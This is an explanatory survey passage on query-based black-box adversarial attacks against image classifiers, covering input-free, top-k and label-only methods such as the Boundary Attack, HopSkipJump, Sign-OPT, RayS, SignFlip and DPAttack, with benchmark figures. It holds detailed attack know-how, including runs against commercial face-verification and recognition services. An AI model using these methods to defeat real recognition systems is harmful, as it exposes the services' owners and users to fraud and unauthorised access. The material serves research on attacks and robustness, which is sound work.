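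Much of the work in the partial-information attack is making a picture of a toaster look like a cat. Some attackers don't need this, because they don't care what the final picture looks like. Someone trying to unlock a device that uses face recognition, for instance, may only need it to accept some picture, and may have no photograph of an authorised face to start from.

Du, Fang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Query Efficient Black-box Attacks*, call this an input-free attack. The attacker can start from any image, and they usually use a plain grey one with every pixel value at 0.5. The attack has no perturbation budget, so the result isn't an adversarial example in the usual sense, and the attack's query counts aren't comparable with those of attacks that must stay close to a clean image.

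To save queries, the attack estimates the gradient for a small region, typically 64 by 64 pixels, and repeats the change across the whole image. With full scores, it reached all 1,000 ImageNet classes on Inception-v3 in an average of 1,701 queries. The paper's headline query figure doesn't apply to the top-k setting.

For services that return only the top k scores, Du and colleagues use a two-stage attack that starts from a grey image. The classifier often gives this image a label such as "non-animal", which no attacker would want as a target. The first stage lowers that label's score until the label drops out of the top k. This is an ordinary untargeted attack, so the score it needs is visible throughout. The attacker then chooses a target from the labels now on the list and raises its score, taking smaller steps whenever a larger one would push the target off the list.

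The attack therefore never needs a hidden score or a picture of the target class, but it gives the attacker much less choice of target. If the labels that replace "non-animal" are five kinds of bird, the attacker can target one of those birds but not an unrelated class such as "toaster". This makes the goal easier than in the tests by Ilyas and colleagues, where the target was chosen at random from 1,000 classes.

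Du and colleagues report one run on each of three systems:

| System | Starting label | Target | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, top 20 scores | not given | whistle, 5th on the list at 1.21% | 10,820 to reach first place |
| Clarifai's food recognition | vegetable, 87.7% | apple, 13th on the list | about 5,000 to reach 90% |
| Baidu's animal recognition, top 5 scores | non-animal | purple heron, last of the five | 3,900 to reach first place |

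Only the run on Baidu's service used both stages. The attack took 1,500 queries to push "non-animal" out of the top five and another 2,400 to bring purple heron to the top. Purple heron's score was then 0.0421, and a further 3,000 queries raised it to 0.243, about ten times the score of the next label. In the other two runs, the target already appeared in the response to the grey image, so the attack could start by raising the target's score.

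The run on Inception-v3 took over six times as many queries as the full-score average, even though whistle started in fifth place. One run isn't enough to establish a typical query count, but Du and colleagues give a reason to expect the top-k version to be slower. The attack has to use small steps and weak noise to keep the target on the list, and progress was slow and unsteady with their usual normally distributed noise. They switched to Laplace noise, whose distribution has a sharper peak, and found it worked better.

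## How can an attack work from the predicted label alone?

Every attack described so far uses at least one score. In the label-only setting the attacker has no scores, which hinders untargeted attacks as much as targeted ones.

With the cat photograph, the noise in an NES estimate might move the score for tabby cat from 0.59 to 0.591 or 0.589, but the label stays "tabby cat", so every difference is zero. Random search also gets stuck, because no change lowers the loss. Cheng, Le and colleagues point out in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018) that a loss computed from labels is a step function. It is flat almost everywhere and jumps at the decision boundary, so away from the boundary there is no slope to follow.

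A tiny change to an image at the decision boundary can flip its label, so label-only attacks search mostly there. Reaching the boundary takes few queries, because the label must change somewhere on the straight line between the clean image and any image the classifier labels differently, however different the two look.

### Rebuilding a score from labels

One approach is to turn labels back into something like a score and then run an attack that needs scores. Ilyas and colleagues did this for a classifier that returns a ranked list of k labels, where k may be 1. They first give each picture a discretized score based on the target's place in the list:

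R(x) = k − rank of the target class

With three labels, a target in first place scores 2, one in second place 1 and one in third place 0. This is still a step function, so they smooth it by averaging over noisy copies of the picture:

Ŝ(x) = (1/n) × sum over i of R(x + μδ_i)

Each δ_i is a noise pattern with values drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, and μ sets its strength. If toaster comes first in 20 of 50 copies, second in 20 and third in 10, then Ŝ is (20 × 2 + 20 × 1) / 50 = 1.2. With a single label, the proxy amounts to the share of noisy copies that the classifier labels "toaster". A picture that is still labeled "toaster" in 45 of 50 noisy copies is probably further inside toaster's region than one that is still labeled "toaster" in 30, so the attack can use robustness to noise in place of confidence.

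The rest is the partial-information attack with Ŝ in place of the target's score.

When the classifier returned only one label per query, the attack succeeded on 90% of 100 ImageNet pictures, with a median of 2.7 million queries. The classifier, the perturbation budget and the random choice of targets were the same as in the tests with scores. At Clarifai's 2018 price, 2.7 million queries would have cost about $6,500.

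Nearly all of the extra queries go toward estimating the scores. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 noisy copies per score and 50 scores per gradient estimate, so each gradient estimate took 2,500 queries instead of 50. The label-only attack's median query count is about 54 times the 49,624 of the attack that uses the top score, which suggests that both attacks took roughly the same number of steps.

The proxy is also noisy. When about half of the 50 copies keep the label, the standard error of that share is 7 percentage points, which can easily hide the effect of a small nudge. And because μ was only 0.001, a picture well inside toaster's region would keep its label in all 50 copies, so a small nudge would change neither the label nor the proxy.

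### Walking along the boundary

In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which needs no scores. The attacker starts with a picture the model already mislabels and tries to bring it closer to the clean one while keeping the label wrong, whereas most full-score attacks stay close to the clean picture and look for a change that makes the model mislabel it. The attacker can calculate the distance between the two pictures without querying the model, and so needs queries only to check whether the label is still wrong.

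The attack works as follows.

1. Start from a picture with a wrong label. For an untargeted attack, this can be random noise that the classifier doesn't call a tabby cat. For a targeted attack, it is a picture that the classifier assigns to the target class.
2. Take a small random step sideways, so that the picture stays at the same distance from the clean one.
3. If the label is still wrong, take a small step toward the clean picture.
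4. Keep the new picture if its label is still wrong, and otherwise go back to the previous one.
5. Repeat from step 2.

The sideways steps let the picture move along the boundary to places closer to the clean picture. They also help the attack choose its step sizes. If the boundary is nearly flat over the length of a step, about half of the sideways steps should keep the wrong label. If far fewer do, the boundary curves too much over that length, so the attack shortens the steps. It adjusts the inward steps in a similar way, and has converged when they shrink almost to zero.

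On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack's final untargeted perturbations were about as small as those of white-box attacks. The median squared change per pixel value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for the Carlini–Wagner attack and 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ for DeepFool. But the Boundary Attack made about 1.2 million queries per picture. A good part of those queries went into improvements too small for a person to see. In one targeted example, the picture clearly looked like a cat to a human after about 10,000 queries, while the classifier still labeled it a Dalmatian.

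Brendel and colleagues also attacked two Clarifai models, one for brand names and one for celebrities. The models returned confidence scores, but the researchers passed only the top name to the attack. Some perturbations were as small as those on ImageNet, but most were larger and left slightly noticeable noise in some pictures. The researchers show selected examples and give no success rate, so the test shows only that such attacks were possible.

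Ilyas and colleagues, working at the same time, noted that the Boundary Attack resembles the partial-information attack. Both can start from a picture of the target class and alternate between moving toward the clean picture and protecting the wrong label. The partial-information attack uses a score to choose which way to move, while the Boundary Attack has to guess.

The Boundary Attack wastes information when it discards a guessed sideways step that restores the original label, because that result shows which side of the boundary the step landed on.

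### A boundary in two dimensions

A small example shows what an attacker can learn from such failures. Suppose a picture has only two pixels, whose values x and y can be any real numbers. The clean picture is the point (0, 0), and the label flips wherever x + 2y is at least 2, so the boundary is the straight line through (2, 0) and (0, 1). The attacker doesn't know the boundary, but does know that (3, 0) has the wrong label.

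Binary search finds the boundary between (0, 0) and (3, 0). Each query tests the midpoint of the interval that still contains the boundary.

| Query | Label | Boundary is between |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 0) | original | 1.5 and 3 |
| (2.25, 0) | wrong | 1.5 and 2.25 |
| (1.875, 0) | original | 1.875 and 2.25 |
| (2.063, 0) | wrong | 1.875 and 2.063 |
| (1.969, 0) | original | 1.969 and 2.063 |
| (2.016, 0) | wrong | 1.969 and 2.016 |

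Six queries narrow the interval to less than 0.05, and every further query halves it. The true crossing is at (2, 0), a distance of 2 from the clean picture, but the nearest point on the boundary is (0.4, 0.8), which is only 2/√5, or about 0.894, away. To get there, the attacker has to find out which way the boundary slopes.

### Estimating the boundary's direction

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, estimate this slope from labels alone. They define φ(x) as +1 if the label of x is wrong (or, in a targeted attack, is the target) and −1 otherwise. At a point x on the boundary, the attacker draws B random directions u_b of length 1, takes a tiny step of size δ in each, and averages:

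g = (1/B) × sum over b of φ(x + δu_b) · u_b

A direction that leads to the wrong label counts positively, and one that leads back to the original label counts negatively. The components parallel to the boundary tend to cancel, leaving an average that points straight across it. With δ = 0.1 at the point (2, 0), five directions give:

| Direction u | Label after the step | φ | φ · u |
|---|---|---|---|
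| (1, 0) | wrong | +1 | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | wrong | +1 | (0, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | original | −1 | (1, 0) |
| (0, −1) | original | −1 | (0, 1) |
| (0.8, −0.6) | original | −1 | (−0.8, 0.6) |

The average, (0.24, 0.52), points in nearly the same direction as the true perpendicular, (1, 2). Three of the five steps restored the original label, and they contributed as much as the other two. A real picture has many more dimensions, so the estimate is far rougher.

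The formula closely resembles the NES estimate, with a label in place of the score. But it works only near the boundary, since elsewhere every φ is the same and the average contains nothing but noise. Binary search never lands exactly on the boundary either, so one label usually turns up more often than the other. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright correct for this by subtracting the average label φ̄:

g = (1/(B − 1)) × sum over b of (φ(x + δu_b) − φ̄) · u_b

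If all B labels agree, this version gives zero instead of a random direction.

The complete attack repeats three operations.

1. Use binary search to move the current picture onto the boundary, along the line toward the clean picture.
2. Estimate the perpendicular direction there. The first round uses 100 queries, and round t uses 100 × √t.
3. Step in that direction, away from the boundary and into the wrong-label region. The first step tried has a length equal to the distance from the clean picture divided by √t. Halve it until the label is wrong, then return to operation 1.

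The third operation can move the picture further from the clean one, but the next binary search brings it closer than it was before either step. In the example, the attacker moves from (2, 0) to about (2.84, 1.82), then searches back toward (0, 0) and meets the boundary at about (0.88, 0.56). This round cuts the distance to the clean picture from 2 to 1.04.

The search has to be very precise in high dimensions because nearly all random directions run almost parallel to the boundary. From a point slightly too far away, hardly any tiny step would cross it. For a 224-by-224-pixel colour picture (150,528 values), the recommended precision takes about 26 halvings per search under the ℓ2 norm.

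Chen, Jordan and Wainwright compared their attack with the Boundary Attack on 100 ImageNet pictures and ResNet-50. These are the median ℓ2 distances from the clean pictures:

| Queries | Boundary Attack, untargeted | HopSkipJump, untargeted | Boundary Attack, targeted | HopSkipJump, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.86 | 9.75 | 87.49 | 71.99 |
| 5,000 | 31.95 | 2.30 | 82.91 | 38.79 |
| 20,000 | 2.71 | 0.84 | 40.92 | 10.95 |

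HopSkipJump was ahead throughout, but its targeted distance after 20,000 queries was still larger than its untargeted distance after 1,000. One likely reason is that the targeted attack starts from an arbitrary image of the target class, and the part of the decision boundary it can reach from there may not be close to the original image.

### Measuring the distance along a ray

Cheng, Le and colleagues took a different view of the same geometry a year earlier. Their attack, OPT, searches for a direction instead of a picture. For each direction θ, they define the distance at which a straight line from the clean picture x₀ first reaches a wrong label:

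D(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which the label of x₀ + λ · θ/‖θ‖ is wrong

The direction with the smallest D gives the closest adversarial example. For a targeted attack, D is the distance to the first point with the target label. A small change in direction usually changes D only slightly, so D behaves like an ordinary loss even though the labels themselves change abruptly. This also holds for decision trees, whose scores change in jumps, and Cheng, Le and colleagues successfully attacked such a model.

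For a new direction, the attacker first checks points at regular intervals along the ray until the label changes, then uses binary search within the last interval. The first step is needed because a ray may cross several boundaries, and binary search alone could find a later crossing. Once the attacker knows the distance to the boundary in a nearby direction, they only need to search around that value, widening the range by 1% at a time.

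OPT then estimates the gradient of D by finite differences:

g = (D(θ + βu) − D(θ)) / β · u

Here u is a random noise pattern and β is 0.005. The attack averages 20 such estimates and moves θ in the opposite direction to reduce the distance. Full-score attacks apply the same technique to the loss, but this attack needs a separate search for each value of D, which can take tens of queries. In untargeted tests on ResNet-50, OPT reached an average ℓ2 distance of 4.71 after 127,086 queries, while the Boundary Attack reached 5.98 after 123,407.

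*Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) removed most of these searches. The attacker can check whether the boundary is closer along a nearby direction with one query, placed at the old distance along the new direction. If the label there is wrong, the query point is already past the boundary, so the boundary is closer in the new direction. If the label is still the original one, the boundary is presumably farther away.

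In the two-dimensional example, the distance along (1, 0) is 2. To test the direction (1, 0.1), the attacker scales it to length 2 and queries the resulting point, (1.990, 0.199). There x + 2y is 2.388, so the label is wrong and the distance in the new direction is shorter. Finding out how much shorter would take a new binary search, which would give 1.675, still almost twice the minimum of 0.894. The same test for (1, −0.1) gives x + 2y = 1.592 and the original label, and the distance in that direction is longer, at 2.512.

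| Direction | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|
| (1, −0.1) | 2.512 |
| (1, 0) | 2 |
| (1, 0.1) | 1.675 |
| (1, 1) | 0.943 |
| (1, 2) | 0.894 |
| (1, 3) | 0.904 |

Sign-OPT combines many of these tests into an estimate of which way to turn:

g = sum over q of sign(D(θ + εu_q) − D(θ)) · u_q

The attack starts from the best of 100 random directions. It uses 200 random patterns u_q for each estimate g, and each sign takes one query. Here ε is a small constant, not the perturbation budget. The attack then moves θ in the direction opposite to g and runs a binary search only to measure the distance along the new direction.

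After 30,000 queries in an untargeted attack on ResNet-50, the average ℓ2 distance from the clean picture was 2.99 for Sign-OPT, 16.77 for OPT and 17.40 for the Boundary Attack. On smaller pictures, Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump needed similar numbers of queries, though HopSkipJump was slightly faster at first and Sign-OPT sometimes ended up closer to the clean picture. The similarity isn't surprising, because both attacks add up random patterns according to which side of the boundary a query falls on.

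A later attack, *ADBA* (2024), saves further searches by comparing two candidate directions at the same approximate boundary distance. If the label is wrong in one direction and correct in the other, the attacker knows the first is better without measuring the exact boundary distance in either.

### Searching without gradients

HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT use hundreds of queries to estimate a gradient before taking a step. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) argues that attacks that estimate a gradient still have difficulty with high-dimensional inputs, particularly under the ℓ∞ norm. Some attacks therefore do not estimate a gradient.

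Under the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker can also narrow the search by moving every pixel value by the full amount, up or down, as Square Attack does. *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) therefore considers only directions made up of +1s and −1s. The attack begins with all +1s and measures the distance to the boundary. It then flips the signs of a block of pixel values and queries the classifier once along the new direction, at the shortest distance found so far. If the label is still the original one, the attack drops that direction; if the label is wrong, a binary search measures the new, shorter distance. The first block is the whole image, followed by halves, quarters and so on.

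RayS uses the same single-query test as Sign-OPT. When a direction fails the test, Sign-OPT adds it to its gradient estimate with the opposite sign, while RayS moves on to the next block.

In the two-dimensional example, RayS starts with the direction (1, 1) and finds the boundary at (0.667, 0.667). It then tries flipping both signs, only the first, and only the second, and rules out each of these three directions with one query. The result is the best possible perturbation under the ℓ∞ norm, with a largest change of 0.667. The nearest point under the ℓ2 norm, (0.4, 0.8), changes one value by 0.8. This helps explain why attacks designed for one norm can do badly under the other.

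Chen and Gu tested untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures per model, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries:

| Attack | Success, ResNet-50 | Median queries, ResNet-50 | Success, Inception-v3 | Median queries, Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 14.2% | 656 | 21.9% | 1,674 |
| Sign-OPT | 36.0% | 2,434 | 39.9% | 1,625 |
| HopSkipJump | 19.9% | 183 | 23.7% | 362 |
| RayS | 99.8% | 296 | 98.9% | 370 |

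The medians cover only successful attacks, so HopSkipJump's low figures come from roughly the easiest fifth of the pictures. Its success rate on ResNet-50 is also suspiciously low. When Chen, Jordan and Wainwright tested it on another ResNet-50, the median ℓ∞ distance was 0.017 after 5,000 queries, so at least half of the attacks were well within a budget of 0.05. RayS may still be the better attack under this norm, but the table probably overstates its lead.

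SignFlip also works with signs, but chooses them at random. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (not the team behind ZOO) introduced it in *Boosting Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Random Sign Flip*. The attack starts from a picture with a wrong label, uses binary search to bring it near the boundary, and then repeats two steps that take one query each.

1. Shrink the perturbation. Add a small amount to each value of the perturbation or subtract it, at random, then clip every value to a slightly smaller maximum. The amount is initially 0.004, about one brightness level out of 255. Keep the result if the label is still wrong.
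2. Flip the signs of a few randomly chosen values, at first about 0.1% of them. Keep the result if the label is still wrong.

Every ten rounds, the attack adjusts both step sizes. It increases a step size if more than 70% of recent attempts succeeded and decreases it if fewer than 30% did.

Only the first step, shrinking the change, brings the picture closer to the clean one. When the researchers looked at the scores hidden from the attack, they found that every successful shrinking step had lowered the target's score and raised the original class's, leaving less margin for further changes. A sign flip keeps the largest change to any pixel the same, and some flips raise the target's score again. The attack can't tell which flips do this, but a flip that moves the picture back across the boundary fails immediately, so the surviving flips are better than a random selection.

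On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, removing this step cut the success rate from 95.4% to 9.1% for untargeted attacks (limited to 2,000 queries) and from 99.4% to 0.2% for targeted ones (limited to 10,000). Random flips probably work as well as they do because many quite different sign patterns succeed on the same picture, so the search doesn't have to find one in particular. For 87.8% of the ImageNet pictures in one test, even the two most similar of 100 targeted perturbations agreed on fewer than 55% of their signs.

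The researchers also tried SignFlip on a face-verification service from the Chinese company Tencent, converting its similarity score into a yes or no. Within 5,000 queries, SignFlip changed the answer for 9 of 10 pairs of photographs, compared with 2 for HopSkipJump and 1 for the Boundary Attack. Ten pairs are too few for a reliable success rate, but the test shows that the attack can work on a model the researchers didn't train.

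*RobustBlack* (2024) notes that SignFlip is designed for the ℓ∞ norm, so it may do worse under ℓ2, and that it depends on a good starting picture. Under ℓ∞ it is a strong attack, and it mostly beat the top-k attack adapted by Suya and colleagues.

For the ℓ2 norm, *SurFree* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2020) replaces the gradient estimate with elementary geometry. The attacker starts with a known boundary point, picks a random direction perpendicular to the line from there to the clean picture, and considers only the plane containing that line and direction. If the boundary is flat, its nearest point to the clean picture in that plane lies on the circle whose diameter runs from the clean picture to the known boundary point. In the example, this circle has centre (1, 0) and radius 1, and it passes through (0.4, 0.8), the nearest point on the whole boundary. As the attacker moves from (2, 0)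 along the correct side of the circle, every point has the wrong label until the boundary and the original label after it, so binary search can find the crossing.

In two dimensions, one search is enough. A real picture has many more dimensions, so SurFree looks for the best point in one random plane at a time. Each successful search brings the altered picture closer to the clean one, whereas HopSkipJump makes no progress while it collects labels for an estimate. SurFree therefore reduced the distance faster over the first few hundred to a thousand queries, even though real boundaries are only approximately flat.

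### What comes from full-score attacks

Much of the machinery in these attacks comes from the full-score setting. What the attacker measures, and how, is mostly different.

| Attack | Technique from full-score attacks | What makes it work with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy score | NES | counting how many noisy copies keep the target label |
| Boundary Attack | random search | starting with a wrong label and reducing the distance |
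| HopSkipJump | averaging random nudges, as in NES | taking the nudges at the boundary, found by binary search |
| OPT | finite differences | using the distance to the boundary as the loss |
| Sign-OPT | finite differences, signs only | comparing two directions with one query |
| RayS | flipping signs in ever smaller blocks, as in SignHunter | measuring distances along rays |
| SignFlip | random search | shrinking the perturbation while the label stays wrong |

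With only a label to go on, random search needed a new rule for accepting changes. Square Attack keeps a change if the loss falls, while the Boundary Attack and SignFlip keep one if the picture is still misclassified. This rule requires a picture that is already misclassified, so these attacks can't start from the clean picture as Square Attack does. The targeted top-k attack of Ilyas and colleagues also starts from a misclassified picture, so this isn't unique to the label-only setting.

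Label-only attacks add binary search and boundary geometry to the full-score techniques, but both are older than attacks on neural networks. Maho and colleagues trace them to research on digital watermarks, invisible marks that identify an image's owner. A watermark detector returns only yes or no, so someone trying to remove the mark with as little damage to the image as possible faces the same problem as a label-only attacker. By 1997, watermark researchers were using binary search to reach the detector's boundary and estimating its gradient there. Maho and colleagues consider HopSkipJump very similar to a later watermark attack, the Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack.

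## How much does the loss of scores cost the attacker?

In theory, an attacker near the decision boundary who learns only whether a step helped needs only about 1.6 times as many queries as one who learns exactly how much it helped. In experiments, the increase is usually larger and depends on the attacker's goal. The best recent untargeted label-only attack needs a few dozen queries on a typical picture, while a full-score attack needs about ten. Targeted label-only attacks still fail on many pictures, even with more queries than full-score attacks need.

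### What the size of a slope is worth

To make a single gradient estimate, the attacker tests q random directions u_1, …, u_q, which are perpendicular unit vectors, on an image with d pixel values. Let g be the true gradient, scaled to length 1, and let a_i = g · u_i be the slope along u_i. A useful measure of the estimate's quality is the squared cosine of its angle to g, because on a smooth loss the expected progress from one well-chosen step is proportional to this value.

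With exact slopes, the estimate is the sum of a_i · u_i, and its squared cosine is a_1² + … + a_q². Over a full set of d perpendicular directions these squares would add up to 1, so each averages 1/d:

expected squared cosine, exact slopes = q/d

With signs alone, the attacker has to give every direction the same weight. The estimate is the sum of sign(a_i) · u_i, which has length √q, so its squared cosine is (|a_1| + … + |a_q|)² / q. Multiplying out the square gives q terms that average 1/d and q(q − 1) terms that average (2/π)/d. This leads to a formula that Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, use to correct the length of their gradient estimates:

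expected squared cosine, signs only = (1/d) · ((2/π)(q − 1) + 1)

A 299 × 299 colour picture has d = 268,203 input values. With q = 200 directions, the expected squared cosine between the estimated and true gradients is about 0.00075 for exact slopes and 0.00048 for signs. The corresponding cosines are roughly 0.027 and 0.022, so both estimates are almost at right angles to the true gradient. The attacker needs about 314 signs to match 200 exact slopes, and the ratio of signs to slopes approaches π/2, or about 1.57, as q grows.

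The loss is small because the attacker already learns from the sign whether to go forward or back along each direction, and the size adds only how much weight to give that direction. In the earlier two-pixel example, the true gradient was (0.4, −0.2). Exact slopes along the two pixel axes recover it, while signs alone give (1, −1), whose squared cosine with the true gradient is 0.9. The squared cosine averages 0.82 over all pairs of perpendicular directions.

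The factor of π/2 assumes that the attacker is already on the boundary, where a single query reveals each sign. It also assumes that the boundary is smooth and that the steps are short enough for it to look flat over their length. The calculation counts one query per direction in both settings. An attacker who measures slopes with pairs of queries, as NES does, uses two per direction, one more than a sign requires. Pairing makes each slope more accurate, but the calculation doesn't account for this.

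Some of the best full-score attacks, such as Square Attack, use only whether a change to the image helps, not how much the scores move. But scores let them check for improvement anywhere, starting right next to the clean image. An attacker who sees only labels can make a comparable check only at the decision boundary, and most of the extra queries seem to go toward reaching that boundary and staying there.

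### Where the larger costs arise

Reading a loss takes one query, but measuring the distance to the boundary takes a binary search. At HopSkipJump's 26 queries per search, measuring 200 slopes would take about 5,200 queries, while 314 signs give an equally good estimate at one query each. This is why Sign-OPT did so much better than OPT. Sign-OPT still needs one search after each step, but this adds only 13% to a round of 200 sign tests.

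The starting point is a bigger problem, because a label-only attack usually has to begin well outside the perturbation budget. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, which introduced an attack called DPAttack in January 2026, compares starting points on ResNet-50:

| Starting direction | Median ℓ∞ distance from the clean picture |
|---|---|
| All +1s, as in RayS | 0.533 |
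| Toward a picture of another class | 0.364 |
| Random normal noise | 0.341 |
| DPAttack's frequency-based noise | 0.069 |

With a budget of 0.05, the first three attackers start with perturbations seven to eleven times too large.

For a targeted attack, even finding a direction that reaches the target class can be hard. Attacks like RayS, which move every pixel value up or down by the same amount, can't move straight toward a picture of the target class. They have to round the difference between that picture and the original image to +1s and −1s, and the rounded direction may miss the class. *GuidedRay* reports that on ImageNet, only 10.1% of directions derived from a picture of the target class reached that class, compared with 0.5% of directions derived from pictures of other classes.

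Having to stay close to the boundary also makes the result depend more on where the attack starts. In *BOSH*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2019) ran Sign-OPT from about 400 random starting directions on one handwritten digit, and the final ℓ2 distances ranged from 1.36 to 1.55. A white-box attack, which can also move through the regions on either side of the boundary, ended mostly between 1.41 and 1.47. The best label-only runs ended closer to the clean image than most white-box runs, but the attacker could not know in advance which runs those would be. On a model made of decision trees, the distances ranged from 0.5 to 1.5.

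Running the attack from many starting points and keeping the best result would solve this, but it would take a great many queries. Xiao and colleagues instead began with 30 directions, regularly dropped the worst, and drew new ones resembling the best so far. This took about a tenth as many queries as full runs from many random starts would have needed.

### Untargeted attacks

Some pictures are so easy to attack that scores make no difference. When Suya and colleagues ran Square Attack against Inception-v3, about 35% of the pictures fooled the classifier on the first query, before the attack had received any feedback.

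DPAttack has considerably reduced the number of queries an attacker needs when working without scores. Before making any queries, it divides the clean picture into blocks and measures how strongly each spatial frequency varies from block to block. It then adds random noise with the same frequency profile and keeps only the signs, which give a starting direction. The idea is that classifiers tend to be most sensitive at the frequencies where natural pictures vary most. DPAttack then improves the direction by flipping groups of signs, as RayS does, but it builds its groups from runs of equal signs instead of cutting the picture into equal parts.

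These are the success rates on ResNet-50 for 200 ImageNet pictures, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05:

| Attack | 50 queries | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 6.0% | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| RayS | 16.5% | 25.0% | 89.5% |
| ADBA | 22.5% | 49.5% | 93.5% |
| DPAttack | 55.0% | 66.0% | 97.5% |

The frequency-based start and the new grouping raised the success rate only when used together. On a vision transformer, with 500 queries per picture, ADBA's search succeeded on 75.5% of pictures whether it started from all +1s or from the frequency-based direction. DPAttack's search, which uses the new grouping, also reached 75.5% from all +1s, where there are no separate runs to group, and reached 85.5% with the frequency-based start.

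The norm, budget and type of model are the same as in the original tests of Square Attack and RayS, so a rough comparison with full scores is possible:

| Attack | Feedback | Query limit | Success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, original test | full scores | 10,000 | 100% | 11 |
| RayS, original test | label only | 10,000 | 99.8% | 296 |
| RayS, 2026 test | label only | 5,000 | 100% | 263 |
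| DPAttack, 2026 test | label only | 5,000 | 100% | 39 |

The two results for RayS are close, which suggests that the tests were about equally hard. If so, losing the scores multiplied the median number of queries by about 27 in 2020 and by about 3.5 in 2026. The averages are even closer, at 180 queries for DPAttack and 73 for Square Attack. DPAttack uses about 15 queries on every picture to choose a block size, which accounts for much of the remaining difference on easy pictures.

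However, ResNet-50 is an easy target. On an ImageNet model trained to resist adversarial examples, DPAttack did only slightly better than RayS, succeeding on 48.5% of pictures within 1,000 queries compared with 44.5%. About half of the pictures withstood both attacks.

### Targeted attacks

Suya and colleagues report the widest gap: the best label-only attack succeeded on 20% of pictures within 10,000 queries, while attacks with full scores succeeded on nearly all of them. The comparison appears in a discussion of targeted attacks, and their standard tests use 100 ImageNet pictures and an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, or about 0.063. They don't name the target model or the attacks they compared, although the label-only one is presumably SignFlip, which they use in the experiment just before. With 100 pictures, chance could move the 20% up or down by eight points, far too little to explain the gap.

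Newer results also show a wide gap. GuidedRay, from September 2026, focuses on finding a starting direction. It randomly alters a picture of the target class by adding noise, rotating, cropping or changing the colours. It then rounds the difference between the altered picture and the clean picture to +1s and −1s, and uses one query to test a single point in that direction. If the classifier returns the target label, GuidedRay measures the distance and continues with RayS's search. Otherwise it tries another altered picture.

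The alterations help because near-identical directions tend to fail together. On CIFAR-10, at least one of 200 similar directions reached the target class in 73% of trials, compared with 98% for 200 varied directions.

The table shows targeted success rates after 5,000 queries, with one picture of the target class available. The Bounce attack estimates the boundary's direction from labels, much as HopSkipJump does. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

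| Attack | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ budget 0.03 | CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ budget 0.03 | ImageNet, ℓ∞ budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 8.0% | 1.3% | 6.1% |
| RayS | 38.9% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| HopSkipJump | 51.8% | 16.6% | 35.5% |
| Bounce | 69.5% | 26.1% | 29.0% |
| GuidedRay | 81.0% | 30.4% | 40.2% |

With the same budget and the same kind of model, GuidedRay's success rate falls from 81.0% with 10 classes to 30.4% with 100. A direction is less likely to reach the target class when there are more classes. Increasing the number of pictures of the target class to 30 raises the success rate on ImageNet from 40.2% to 77.4%, which supports the view that the starting direction is a major bottleneck.

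Square Attack's targeted version succeeded on every ImageNet picture with an ℓ∞ perturbation budget of 0.05 and a median of 2,859 queries. GuidedRay had four times that perturbation budget and 5,000 queries, but failed on most pictures when it had only one picture of the target class. The tests used different models (Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121), but the larger perturbation budget should have favoured GuidedRay.

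Under the ℓ2 norm, researchers usually report how close the attack gets to the clean picture. Xu and colleagues improved on Sign-OPT with an attack called ARS-OPT. It uses the same single-query sign test but adds momentum: it keeps a running record of past steps and estimates the gradient a little ahead of the current direction, where the search seems to be going. A variant, ARS-OPT-S, draws its random patterns from a space of 56 × 56 × 3 values instead of 299 × 299 × 3. These are the mean ℓ2 distances for targeted attacks on Inception-v4, with the same starting pictures for every attack:

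| Attack | 2,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 79.00 | 32.95 | 19.52 |
| Sign-OPT | 65.20 | 27.53 | 16.28 |
| ARS-OPT | 65.53 | 24.02 | 12.69 |
| ARS-OPT-S | 59.15 | 15.37 | 7.38 |

Xu and colleagues count an attack as successful if the distance is below √(0.001 · d), which is 16.4 for images of this size. After 20,000 queries, the average distance for HopSkipJump is still above that limit, while the average for ARS-OPT-S is less than half the limit.

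Momentum accounts for only part of the improvement. Without the smaller space, ARS-OPT did slightly worse than Sign-OPT in untargeted attacks on the same model, with a mean distance of 9.30 against 8.79 after 10,000 queries. The smaller space cuts the number of dimensions from 268,203 to 9,408. According to the formula, this would make the squared cosine 28.5 times larger if the whole gradient lay within the smaller space, but the real gain is smaller because part of the gradient lies outside it.

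The same substitution works for exact slopes, and ZOO already used coarse perturbations with full scores in 2017. Among label-only attacks, QEBA already searched a smaller space in 2020. It reached 9.25 in the same targeted test and beat ARS-OPT-S in the untargeted one, 3.66 to 3.92 (lower is better).

Xu and colleagues also prove that, for an idealised version of their attack, the gap to the best possible result shrinks in proportion to 1/T² after T steps, compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. The proof assumes that the boundary distance is a smooth, convex function of the direction, so any local minimum is also the global minimum. The spread of results that Xiao and colleagues found suggests that, for real classifiers, this function has several distinct local minima.

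### Why results from separate papers don't line up

Measurements of the same attack can differ widely. In their original tests of HopSkipJump, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright found a median ℓ2 distance of 10.95 after 20,000 targeted queries. Xu and colleagues reported 19.52 for the same number of queries, nearly twice as large.

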